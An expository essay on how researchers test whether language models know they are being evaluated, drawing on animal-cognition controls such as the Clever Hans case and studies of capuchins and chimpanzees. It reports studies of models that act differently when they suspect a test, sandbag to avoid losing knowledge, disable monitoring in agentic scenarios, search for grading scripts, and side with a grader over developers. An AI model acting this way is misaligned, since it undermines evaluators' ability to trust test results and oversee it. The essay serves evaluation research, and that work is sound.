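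Vonk, who had proposed the bucket version with Povinelli, replied that the chimpanzees could move freely in the opaque bucket and might not learn that it stopped them from doing anything. Andrews answered that they would then have no reason to avoid a person wearing it, even if they had a concept of seeing. That answer is less convincing, because a chimpanzee might want a person to see its begging gesture even if the bucket had never stopped it from doing anything.

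Andrews argues that researchers should judge whether apes understand minds on the whole body of evidence, since nobody relies on a single test to conclude that other people do. The arguments above suggest a general objection, that a critic can always write a rule afterwards that links the visible circumstances to an animal's behaviour, so no result would ever count as evidence of a concept. Andrews thinks this objection goes too far, because it would also apply to tests of people. In a classic test, a child watches a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and leave, and then sees Maxi's mother move it to a cupboard. Four-year-olds usually say that Maxi will look in the box. Psychologists have taken this as a sign that the child understands false beliefs, but a child could also give that answer by using the rule that people look for things where they left them.

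Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that fitting the data does little to support a hypothesis that would have fitted any data. She borrows the example of a man who shoots holes in a board and then draws a target around them. The holes fit the hypothesis that he is a good shot perfectly, but they would have fitted it wherever they landed. The claim that chimpanzees understand seeing has led to predictions that could have failed. Halina would take a rival explanation seriously only if it had evidence of its own.

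Andrews and Halina wrote before the video study, and their replies work better against an unlimited supply of rules than against the particular rule that Henley and Povinelli propose. Independent evidence indicates that apes keep track of barriers. Karg and colleagues cite an experiment in which great apes followed a person's gaze about 60% of the time when she looked through a window but only about 30% when she faced an opaque barrier, which is how an animal that tracked unblocked lines would behave.

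Another of Halina's examples helps explain why the video study could not settle the matter. A bathroom scale that registers only whole kilograms can rule out that a marathon runner lost five kilograms, but not that she lost half a kilogram. Similarly, the video study could detect whether apes used their own experience of the barrier, but not whether they understood that experience as seeing or as an unblocked line, because they would look in the same places either way.

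Researchers could separate the two by finding a case where someone can see a thing without a straight line to it, such as in a mirror. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors, as evidence against the idea that apes rely on lines of sight. A sceptic could amend the rule to include lines that bounce off mirrors, but each amendment made after the results are known brings the rule closer to one made to fit them.

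### Capuchins and the ripped foil

The ape studies tried to prevent learning during the test. In *What happened?*, Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) instead let 19 capuchin monkeys learn, then changed the task to find out what they had learned. The experimenter covered two cups with foil. Behind a barrier, she pushed a piece of food through the foil of one cup and left it there, then removed the barrier to reveal the rip. She put the barrier back, poked a stick through the other cup's foil, and let the monkey choose between the two cups. The food always went first for about half the monkeys, and the stick always went first for the others.

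In their first eight trials, the monkeys chose at chance level. Civelek and colleagues then gave them up to 80 trials. Fifteen of the 19 never reached the target of 14 correct choices out of 16, but the monkeys as a group did better than chance over their last 16 training trials, averaging about two-thirds correct.

A monkey could have reached that level with a rule such as "choose the cup that ripped first", which worked every time if the food always went first. The transfer phase therefore reversed the order. On average over its 16 trials, the monkeys again did better than chance, with no significant drop from the end of training. An experimenter who reported only that average might conclude that the monkeys understood what caused the rips and weren't relying on the order.

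On the first transfer trial, however, only 9 of the 19 monkeys chose correctly. The monkeys could find food on these trials, so each could learn from its first choice and had 15 more trials to adjust to the new order. Their later success is therefore weak evidence that they understood the rips from the start of the phase.

The first trial does not settle the question either. If all the monkeys had been following the old order, none would have chosen correctly. If they had kept their two-thirds accuracy, about 13 would have chosen correctly on average, with about a 6% chance of 9 or fewer. The result is more typical of guessing than of full transfer, but 19 choices are too few to rule out partial transfer.

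Four-year-old children did better on the same task, handling the reversal from the first trial on. Children under about 50 months performed at chance on that trial. Only 16 of the 68 children in the main test could correctly explain how they had chosen, so some evidently used the rips before they could explain how.

The monkeys might also have learned a rule that worked in either order, such as watching which cover changed after the experimenter picked up the food. To test this, Civelek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 of the monkeys, replacing the rips with an arbitrary change. The covers were now plain paper, and behind the barrier the experimenter swapped each for one with a black zigzag. A monkey that only watched for a change should have done as well as before. But the group did no better than chance overall in either training or transfer, even though every monkey had quickly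 learned to find food under a zigzag cover when only one of the cups had one.

Like Heyes's comparison of the Direct and Reverse groups, this one tests whether animals learn a rule more easily when it makes sense. It suggests that the monkeys already knew something about how objects make holes and that this helped them learn from the rewards. The monkeys did the paper task after the foil task, so lack of practice cannot explain why they did worse on it, although habits from the foil task might have interfered. Their success with the foil probably involved both knowledge from before the experiment and learning during it.

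### Learning from a single trial

Monkeys with enough practice can learn a great deal from one trial, as the psychologist Harry Harlow found in the 1940s. Capuchins could therefore learn much from one transfer trial, even if they had needed dozens of earlier trials to do moderately well. Harlow gave monkeys two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, only one of which brought a reward. The same pair appeared for a block of trials, with the positions changing at random, and then a new pair replaced it. Harlow's classic experiment used 344 such problems, according to Medin (1972).

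At first the monkeys learned each problem slowly. Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010) report in *Structure learning in action* that in later blocks the monkeys chose correctly more than 95% of the time on the second trial. They could not do better than chance on the first trial, which Medin says "functions solely as an information trial", because nothing about a new pair of objects indicates which one brings food. The monkeys stayed with the first object they chose if it brought food and switched to the other if it didn't.

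Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set. Braun and colleagues explain it as two kinds of learning. Over many problems, the monkeys had learned the structure of the task, in which one object is always rewarded and the other never is. On each new problem, they only needed to learn which object was rewarded, and they could do that from a single outcome. A correct choice on the second trial therefore depends on both prior knowledge of the task and what the monkey learned a few seconds earlier.

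Early success therefore doesn't reliably show what a practised subject already knew. Suppose a monkey gets 50% on the first trial of each problem and 95% on the next five. Its average over the six trials is 87.5%, although it knew nothing about the objects in advance. Pooling only the first five trials, as Povinelli did with the paper bag, would still give 86%.

Language models have met a wide variety of problems in training, including many with worked answers, so they are probably at least as practised as Harlow's monkeys. If a tester asks whether a prompt comes from a test and then marks the answer, the model may need only that one mark to get the next question right. Withholding the marks removes this information, just as hiding the outcome of the first trial would have left Harlow's monkeys guessing on the second.

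## The view that models mostly read cues in the test

Withholding the marks stops a language model from learning from feedback, but it doesn't remove cues in the prompt, such as numbered options or a suspiciously convenient memo. According to the first of the three views, these cues explain most of models' success on situational awareness tests.

The works that best support this view mostly make narrower claims. Some recommend stricter controls without predicting what those controls would show. Others found cue reading in tests of something close to situational awareness.

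### Chimpanzees that ignored the sample

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who test language models should adopt the controls used in animal research. They had made the same argument in a 2024 workshop paper, *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*. *Position* begins with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 20th century for tapping out the answers to sums. Hans was responding to tiny involuntary movements by his owner, who did not know he was giving the answers away.

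Rane and colleagues offer five principles. Experimenters should design controls as if they wanted to prove themselves wrong, vary their materials, and study how a subject fails as well as how often. They should also keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about what produces it, and give the subject a fair chance to succeed. Animal researchers use the label "functional" to keep behaviour and its causes separate. For example, they call it "functional" teaching when adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups, which leaves open whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, a model that can distinguish test transcripts from real ones has functional evaluation awareness, regardless of how it tells them apart.

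To illustrate the first principle, *Position* describes a 1967 study of chimpanzees by Farrer. In each trial, a chimpanzee saw a sample picture and then several others, one of which matched it. The chimpanzees got food for choosing the match and soon did so more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate discriminations that happened to give the right answers, and weren't looking for a match.

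Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, describe the same study but give a different number. In their account, three chimpanzees had memorised 24 sets of four choices and could pick the correct choice in each set even when Farrer showed no sample. Each set always appeared in the same arrangement with the same correct answer, so the animals could ignore the sample.

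Bruner and colleagues found the same thing in their own monkeys. They trained 21 of them on 40 two-choice problems, again in fixed arrangements. Eleven monkeys memorised the arrangements and ten compared the pictures. The two groups needed about the same number of trials to succeed, so their scores could not be used to tell them apart. The difference appeared only on trials without a sample, where the memorisers still chose correctly. After long practice, one monkey chose correctly 98% of the time without a sample on a set of 200 four-choice problems.

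The remedy was to rearrange the problems so that either picture could be correct, on either side. The choices alone no longer revealed the answer, and none of the 13 monkeys that Bruner and colleagues trained this way from the start came to rely on memory. The trials without a sample were an imperfect control, because the monkeys still got a weak shock for a wrong choice and could learn from it.

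A cue that helps with only some of the questions can produce a respectable score. Bruner and colleagues point out that a monkey could do significantly better than chance by memorising only 14 of 40 two-choice problems. It would get about half of the other 26 right by guessing, for a total of 27, or 67.5%. A language model that recognised a familiar benchmark in 35% of the questions and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

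Rane and colleagues applied their principles to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They tested transitive inference, the ability to work out that A is bigger than C given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o answered every simple question correctly. On longer chains, it was right 97% of the time when animal names were in order of size, 92% when random strings replaced the names, and 78% when the order contradicted the animals' real sizes.

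The last version followed the procedure that animal researchers use. Seven words had a hidden order, A to G. GPT-4o saw neighbouring pairs, such as A and B, and learned from feedback that the earlier word was correct. It mastered each pair within three to five trials. Then it had to choose between words that had never appeared together, such as B and F. Each had been correct in one pair and incorrect in another, so only the order determined which was correct. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, which Rane and colleagues treat as roughly chance.

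GPT-4o had apparently learned six answers without the order behind them, much like the chimpanzees with their pictures. But the test may not have given it a fair chance. The task used no word such as "bigger" to suggest an order, and GPT-4o handled random strings well when the prompt stated the order. It may not have inferred that the task called for one. Heyes offered the same kind of explanation for chimpanzees that started badly.

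### Predicting a model's internal states from the text

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of studies in which models reported on their own internal activity, and found that the input could explain much of the models' success. A prompt does not normally describe a model's internal activity, so several studies had taken such reports as evidence of introspection, the ability to monitor one's own internal states.

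The first kind borrows from biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about everyday acts, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. They reduced the model's internal activity on each sentence to a single number and labelled the sentence by whether the number was high or low. In a fresh run, they showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the label of a new one. The model did better than chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activity.

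The number came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a distinction in a model's internal activity. Ji-An and colleagues had trained the probe to separate wrong acts from acceptable ones, so the labels closely matched the meaning of the sentences. The model could have learned from the examples that one label went with bad behaviour.

Singh and colleagues broke this link by randomly shuffling the "wrong" and "acceptable" labels before training the probe. The new probe still measured something real about the model's activity, but its output no longer tracked what the sentences meant. With the original labels, the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 had both scored well above chance. With the shuffled labels, their accuracy fell close to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

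Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels that did not depend on right and wrong, taken from the directions in which the model's activity varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's starting representation of each sentence's words, before any of its layers had processed them. The classifiers were trained on as many examples as the model was given, from 100 to 400, and typically predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

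Singh and colleagues define a good test using mutual information, *I*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *t* be the test sentence, *h*(*t*) the model's internal states as it processes the sentence, and *y*(*t*) the label. In a good test, *I*(*h*(*t*); *y*(*t*)) is high because the label depends on what happens inside the model, while *I*(*t*; *y*(*t*)) is low because the sentence alone reveals little about the label. The biofeedback task can never meet this condition if it is read literally, because with fixed weights the sentence completely determines the internal states, which determine the label. The condition makes sense if *I*(*t*; *y*(*t*)) covers only what an observer without the model's weights could work out from the sentence.

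A second study of this kind, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly each model's internal activity represented the true answer and the false one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The model then had to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", which gave no sign of a conflict. The table gives each method's accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of the three levels.

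| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

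The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every column, but they trained on 450 examples, while the models saw only 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to produce the models' scores, but not that the models used it. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up something simple, such as how common each name is. The relabelling experiment is better evidence of what the models were doing, because their accuracy fell once the cue was gone.

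### Injected thoughts and planted obsessions

The other kind of study changes the model's internal activity directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their minds. On some trials he added the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, and he asked the models whether they noticed anything. They often missed the injection, but they rarely reported one when there was none. The injection leaves the text unchanged, so an outsider could not pass this test by reading the prompt.

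Singh and colleagues suggest that a model could still pass by noticing that something was odd, without recognizing that the oddity was inside it. They added trials that left the internal activity unchanged but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as that the model was obsessed with sushi. They used 32 concepts and four open models: Llama 3.1 in both sizes, Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey used because outsiders have no access to those models' internals.

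With only two answers available, "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma behaved much as Claude had, while Qwen almost never reported an injection of any kind. But Llama and Gemma also reported injected thoughts when the only change was the strange instruction. This first result is weak, because neither answer was right for those trials. A model that had just read that it was obsessed with sushi might reasonably have chosen "injected thought" as the closer answer.

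Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B scored near chance and strongly favoured the answer "injected thought". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen reported either intervention in at most 7.7% of cases and did not distinguish between them, and the smaller Llama guessed. So the models that had seemed to detect changes to their internal states could not distinguish them from changes to their input.

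It is less clear that the models failed because they could not introspect. A model could have identified the trials with the strange instruction just by rereading the prompt. Models that missed an explicit instruction were evidently struggling with the task as a whole, as their preference for one answer also suggests. The results also depended on wording, since Gemma reproduced Lindsey's finding with only one of the two prompts that Singh and colleagues tried. All four models are well behind current ones, which may do better on the version with three answers.

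Singh and colleagues say that their results do not rule out introspection. They also argue that no test of behaviour alone could establish introspection in the strong sense of a separate process that monitors the model's other processing. A model also relies on its own internal states, and nothing else, when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a separate mechanism, such as an intervention that disrupts a model's reports about its processing while leaving the processing intact. Heyes made a similar complaint about the begging tests, that even a perfect score would not have shown what the chimpanzees knew.

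### Format cues inside the model

Researchers have also used linear probes as evidence of evaluation awareness. They train a probe to separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, and if it succeeds, they infer that the model represents the difference. But test prompts usually differ from real ones in format, so the probe may have learned to detect only the format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used Llama 3.1 8B to separate a prompt's format from whether it was a test. She took test questions in benchmark format and real user requests in ordinary prose, then added the two missing combinations. For tests in a casual format, she used the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. For real requests in benchmark format, she had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word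 problems. She trained one probe on the first two kinds of prompt, as is usual, and another on all four.

| Share of prompts that the probe classed as tests | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real request, casual format | Real request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained in the usual way | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

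The usual probe detected benchmark format. It missed every casual test and flagged nearly every real request that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in that format. Length could not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training prompts. Formal tone did not explain it either, since rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. Neither probe flagged any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests that testers use to check safety.

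The second probe's results support the idea that models represent more than format, but less strongly than its high percentages suggest. Nayan and colleagues describe it as recovering a genuine context signal. However, the casual tests all came from one collection of dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten all the real requests in benchmark format, so the probe could have learned to recognise scripted dialogue and DeepSeek-V3's style. Its high scores were on new prompts from the same sources, so they don't rule this out. When Devbunova tried the probe on the two sets of harmful requests, a kind of test it had not been trained on, it classed every prompt as real use.

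Removing one cue often exposes another. *Position* gives the example of Brannon and Terrace, who tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. When they kept the total inked area constant, pictures with more items had smaller items, so the monkeys could have judged by item size instead. Brannon and Terrace ended up using seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different shortcut.

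*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) casts doubt on a wider range of probe results. It reports that the surface form of a prompt in these studies largely predicts whether it counts as a test. Even a probe built to carry no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score. Probes built from different wordings of the same concept differed far more than probes built from one wording and different prompts.

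None of this work on probes directly measures what a model understands. Devbunova herself points out that the researcher chooses the examples a probe learns from, so a probe may perform badly because the examples were poorly chosen, and the model may still represent the difference between tests and real use in a way the probe missed.

### Different wording, different scores

If a model's score mostly reflects features of the test, it should change when the test changes slightly. Early results from Stages-Oversight, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, fit that prediction, though not entirely in the way the cue-reading view would suggest. The test contains 200 real requests to ChatGPT and 200 prompts from benchmarks. It asks the model an indirect question about each, such as whether developers would be likely to find out about a mistake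 in its answer. Most models scored around 50%, no better than guessing. A few of the more advanced ones did far better when the prompt included a long description of how testing differs from real use.

In a 2025 forum study, a researcher whom Laine had mentored suspected that the models had misunderstood the questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, discussed whether a system might record mistakes in general, without connecting this to testing. The right answer for a benchmark prompt was also always "yes", so a model's bias towards "yes" or "no" could affect its score. The researcher instead asked plainly whether each prompt was an evaluation prompt or a deployment prompt, and varied the order of the two options. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now did significantly better than chance. Their predecessors still did not, although the threshold was high, at about 60% after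 correcting for testing 14 models.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the results are still useful for understanding tests. The low scores on the original version came partly from confusing questions, so in this case the wording had hidden an ability. But the researcher also found that the hardest prompts were real requests that looked like tests, with technical content and structured output. Among the test prompts, the less structured and less technical ones were the most confusing. We would expect these mistakes from models that were reading cues.

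The researcher also made a version that required models to act on the distinction between tests and real use. One variant told the model to reply in a different language if the prompt came from a test, or if it came from real use, without saying which it was. Because models tend to stick to the language of the prompt, the researcher compared the results with a baseline in which the choice depended on an imaginary coin flip. Claude 3 Sonnet beat its baseline although it had failed the plain question, while the GPT-4 models that had passed the plain question did not beat theirs. If the three tests measured a single understanding, their results should have agreed more closely, although following such an awkward instruction is also a separate skill.

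Testers can also tell the model the relevant fact and observe how it responds. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added short notes to prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in each language, both without a note and with each of four notes. The study measured how often the models refused, not how often they recognised a test, which they had no need to do when the note announced one. The table gives the change in refusal rate compared with no note, in percentage points, averaged over all models and languages.

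| Note added to the prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team logs and reviews responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag that labels the session a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation, with scores | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The last note had a larger effect in the five Indian languages (14.4 points on average) than in English (10.6). Of all the model and language pairs, Qwen 3 32B in Kannada changed the most, refusing 63.8% of harmful requests without a note and 88.9% with it.

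The last note announced a test and warned that unsafe responses would count as safety failures, which comes close to telling the model what to do. The two notes about logging make a better comparison because they differ only in who reads the responses and why. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 percentage points higher when the reader was a safety team, and it rose for every model in every language.

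A single sentence in the prompt can therefore make a model look noticeably safer. If a safety test contains such a sentence, its results will partly reflect that cue. The models must still have learned in training to respond more cautiously to safety reviewers, so the effect depends on both the prompt and what they learned earlier.

### Facts that the model finds along the way

In agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task, it may come across the relevant facts by itself. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (2025) describes tests of this kind on an Anthropic model. They were run by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers would not approve of. The testers gave the model a task that required it to look through files. They made sure it would find clear information there about its situation,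 such as whether anyone was monitoring it, and would learn that its goal conflicted with what its users or developers wanted.

In one scenario, the testers checked whether the model would disable the monitoring. A model that does so has used a fact about its own oversight, but it read that fact earlier in the same run and need not have known beforehand that anyone monitors AI models. Success is evidence that the model can connect such facts with its own situation and act on them, which is what matters for the scenario, but it is not evidence of what the model understood when the run began.

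Apollo Research also counted how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an artificial scenario or an alignment test. The rate reached 33% in one version of a sandbagging test, in which a model has a reason to do badly on purpose. The testers gave the model ten multiple-choice questions and told it that they were a test of its abilities. The model then found a document explaining that developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored too well. The 33% includes only remarks suggesting that the whole set-up was a test of its honesty, not remarks that the ten questions were a test.

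The document was in the files, but the model had to infer that testers had planted it. In one run it wrote, "This seems like a test of ethical behavior". In the other scenarios, such as the one with the monitoring, it sometimes noticed that the situation was artificial, but Apollo Research found no run in which it worked out which harmful action the testers were watching for.

The 33% is a lower bound, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned tests in at most 1% of runs, which is very weak evidence of what they had noticed. Even full written reasoning can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI ran Apollo Research's tests on a model from late in the training period described earlier, the model reasoned so elaborately about what was going on that the researchers had difficulty telling whether it thought it was in an alignment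 test.

Apollo Research then showed models finished transcripts and asked why the conversation had taken place, without mentioning tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised an alignment test. GPT-4.5 consistently described the sandbagging transcripts as a test of ability, apparently because it believed the instructions at the top of the transcript, which stated that purpose. GPT-4.5 also recognised fewer alignment tests when the transcript was in JSON than when it was in XML, another common data format, while an older Claude model recognised fewer in XML. The data format should not affect how well a model understands a conversation.

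Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that later models actively search for grading scripts during tests, looking for files with names such as grader.py. Anything they find in such a file is information from the episode. But a model that searches for one must already expect that a test has a grader and that the grader might be a file it can open.

### What it takes to read a cue

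The best reply to the view that models mostly read cues rests on that expectation. A cue points to a test only for a reader who knows what tests look like. Farrer's chimpanzees learned which picture went with which display through many rewarded trials in the laboratory. A language model that classifies a prompt as a test on the first question of a new episode has had no earlier trials in that episode to learn from. It already had the association, so cue reading on a first trial is a sign of prior knowledge.

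People also recognise tests from cues. A student who walks into a hall with rows of separate desks and a clock at the front knows there is going to be an exam, and nobody would conclude from this that she doesn't understand exams. But she could also recognise an oral exam, tell a furniture warehouse from an exam hall, and explain what the exam was for. The usual probe in Devbunova's study failed at the first two, and so did Gemma 2 9B, which was sensitive to format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the third when it worked out that a planted document was there to test its honesty.

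The reply is therefore strongest for capable models that reason about a test's purpose. This fits Singh and Chaudhary's finding that the reasons larger models gave shifted from format to context. The reply is much weaker for small models and simple formatting cues, where the prior knowledge may be little more than an association between multiple-choice questions and the word "test". Most of the controlled evidence for cue reading comes from these smaller or older models, because researchers need access to a model's internals for much of this work.

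Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's canon, a rule from animal research against explaining an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a horse. Arithmetic would be astonishing in a horse, so involuntary cues are the natural explanation when a horse seems to do it. A language model was trained on a lot of text about how developers test language models, and using some of what it learned may be no harder for it than picking up an unfamiliar pattern from a few prompts.

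The cue-reading view is right that a score may not carry over to a setting without the cues. If a model sorts prompts by format, it will miss a test that looks like an ordinary request and suspect a test when a user pastes in homework. Whether that habit came from training matters little to an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in real use. It is easier to investigate whether models also have knowledge that survives a change of cues when researchers control what the model learned, and some have done so by training facts about tests into a model themselves.

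## The view that models bring the understanding with them

When researchers train a fact into a model, they know where the model got it. They can take two copies of a model, train only one on documents that contain the fact, and give both the same prompt, which doesn't mention it. If the copies behave differently, cues in the prompt can't explain the difference, because both had the same cues. Heyes's goggles design relied on similar logic, with chimpanzees that had learned opposite things about two rim colours.

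Experiments of this kind provide the clearest support for the view that models learn about testing and oversight in training.

### Learning a test from its description

Berglund and colleagues developed the method in 2023. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by continuing its training on a small amount of new text that described the chatbots. Afterward, they asked it how Pangolin would answer an everyday question about the weather. The prompt neither described Pangolin's task nor gave an example of it, and GPT-3 had to reply without writing out any reasoning. To pass, it had to remember the description and act on it.

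At first this failed. GPT-3 got at most 6% of the answers right after training on 300 identical copies of each description. It got 2% without the training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. The paraphrases raised accuracy even without worked examples of other chatbots' tasks, while the examples made no difference without paraphrases.

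An average of 17% over seven tasks is hard to interpret, because a model that did one task perfectly and failed the rest would score 14%. One chatbot replied to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", which a model could reproduce by associating a name with a phrase. But accuracy rose with model size in two model families, and the same pattern appeared on a different set of tasks. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but the larger ones were better at acting on them.

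A harder version named only the company behind the chatbot. One set of documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and another stated that Pangolin answered in German, so the model had to combine the two facts. The best model got 9% right. But with one prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had combined them.

In another experiment, as with the capuchins and the ripped foil, prior knowledge affected what the learner got out of rewards. Berglund and colleagues trained two copies of Meta's small LLaMA-7B model on the chatbot descriptions, but left Pangolin out of one copy's documents. They then used rewards to train both copies to write film reviews, with a prompt that named Pangolin but did not mention German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more. After 500 training steps, the copy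 that had read about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time and earning 9.16 points on average. The other copy never discovered the bonus for German and levelled off at 0.94 points.

These experiments leave out an important part of situational awareness. GPT-3 had to imitate Pangolin, but it did not have to work out that it was Pangolin, the way Brad Pitt has to work out who he is in the amnesia example. It also already knew how to answer in German. Berglund and colleagues wrote that even a perfect score would not have implied a dangerous level of situational awareness.

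Researchers later found that a model can learn a fact its training documents never state. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers linked by a simple function, such as *x* + 14, without telling it what the function was. The model could then write the function as computer code and work out its inverse, with no examples in the prompt. A model might also piece together how testers work from many documents that each reveal a little, in which case filtering out explicit descriptions of tests would not remove everything it could learn from. The same ability can also mislead a model. According to *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which reports experiments on five language models, models deduce things by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally linked. This gives them sound knowledge in some cases and false beliefs in others.

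### Knowing how benchmarks are built

Pangolin was of no use to GPT-3 outside the experiment, but Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, taught models about real tests. They generated documents totalling about 106 million tokens (words or parts of words) on seven common features of tests: answers that a program can check, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent surroundings, placeholder text and unusual access. The documents described how testers build benchmarks but did not reveal specific test questions.

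Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on these documents and gave them several safety benchmarks. One was Agentic Misalignment, which has a model act as an agent and gives it a reason to do something harmful. They compared two of the models with copies fine-tuned on random web text. They compared the third, Nemotron, with a copy from earlier research that had learned to add notes on data types to its code when it was being tested. The table gives the rate of harmful actions.

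| Harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment | Original model | Trained on test design | Comparison copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | 39.7% | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 37.0% | 8.8% | 41.7% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 18.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The results for Nemotron and Qwen are striking, but GLM's fall can't be attributed to learning about tests, because random web text produced the same fall. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, GLM also refused slightly fewer harmful requests after learning about test design (43.4%, down from 50.0%), while Nemotron's refusals rose from 9.7% to 30.7% and Qwen's from 8.0% to 22.7%.

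Deckenbach and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model never mentioned being tested. Nemotron was still safer on five of six benchmarks, with refusals up 8.9 percentage points on average, and Qwen was safer on four, with refusals up 9.1 points. A developer who searched the models' reasoning for remarks about tests would therefore have missed much of the effect. The language model that searched for these remarks in the study agreed with a human reader 87% of the time, so it may have missed some, but those are unlikely to account for differences this large.

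It is less clear that the models were silently recognising tests, because documents about ethical dilemmas and harmful requests might make a model more careful everywhere. Nemotron did refuse more harmless requests that sound risky (12.2%, up from 4.5%), but Qwen did not (8.2%, down from 8.8%). All these prompts came from benchmarks. If the models had learned to recognise tests, they should be safer on benchmarks than on similar requests from real users, whereas general caution should make them safer on both.

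The study also makes the cue-reading view and this one easier to reconcile. Agentic Misalignment contains conflicting goals and unusual access, both cues that the training documents described. These cues were in the test all along, but Nemotron and Qwen responded to them much more strongly after training on documents that explained what such cues usually mean.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

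A model that behaves well in a test may be doing what its developers want or whatever it expects to score well. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so its behaviour doesn't show which it is doing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

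They used versions of o3 saved at different points in the capabilities training described earlier. It was a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and graders reward its successes, and it included no safety training. From each version they made pairs of copies and trained them on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one pair, the first copy read that OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The second copy read the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers measured

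gap = *R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single),

where *R* is the share of programs that mostly use single quotation marks. A copy that ignored both preferences would behave the same either way, giving a gap of zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe both parties because a belief about one can spread to the other. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. A model might similarly do what the grader likes because it assumes that users like the same thing, but it can't please both when their preferences conflict.

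Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or realise that it was in a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives an example in which GPT-5.5 took such a prompt for a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

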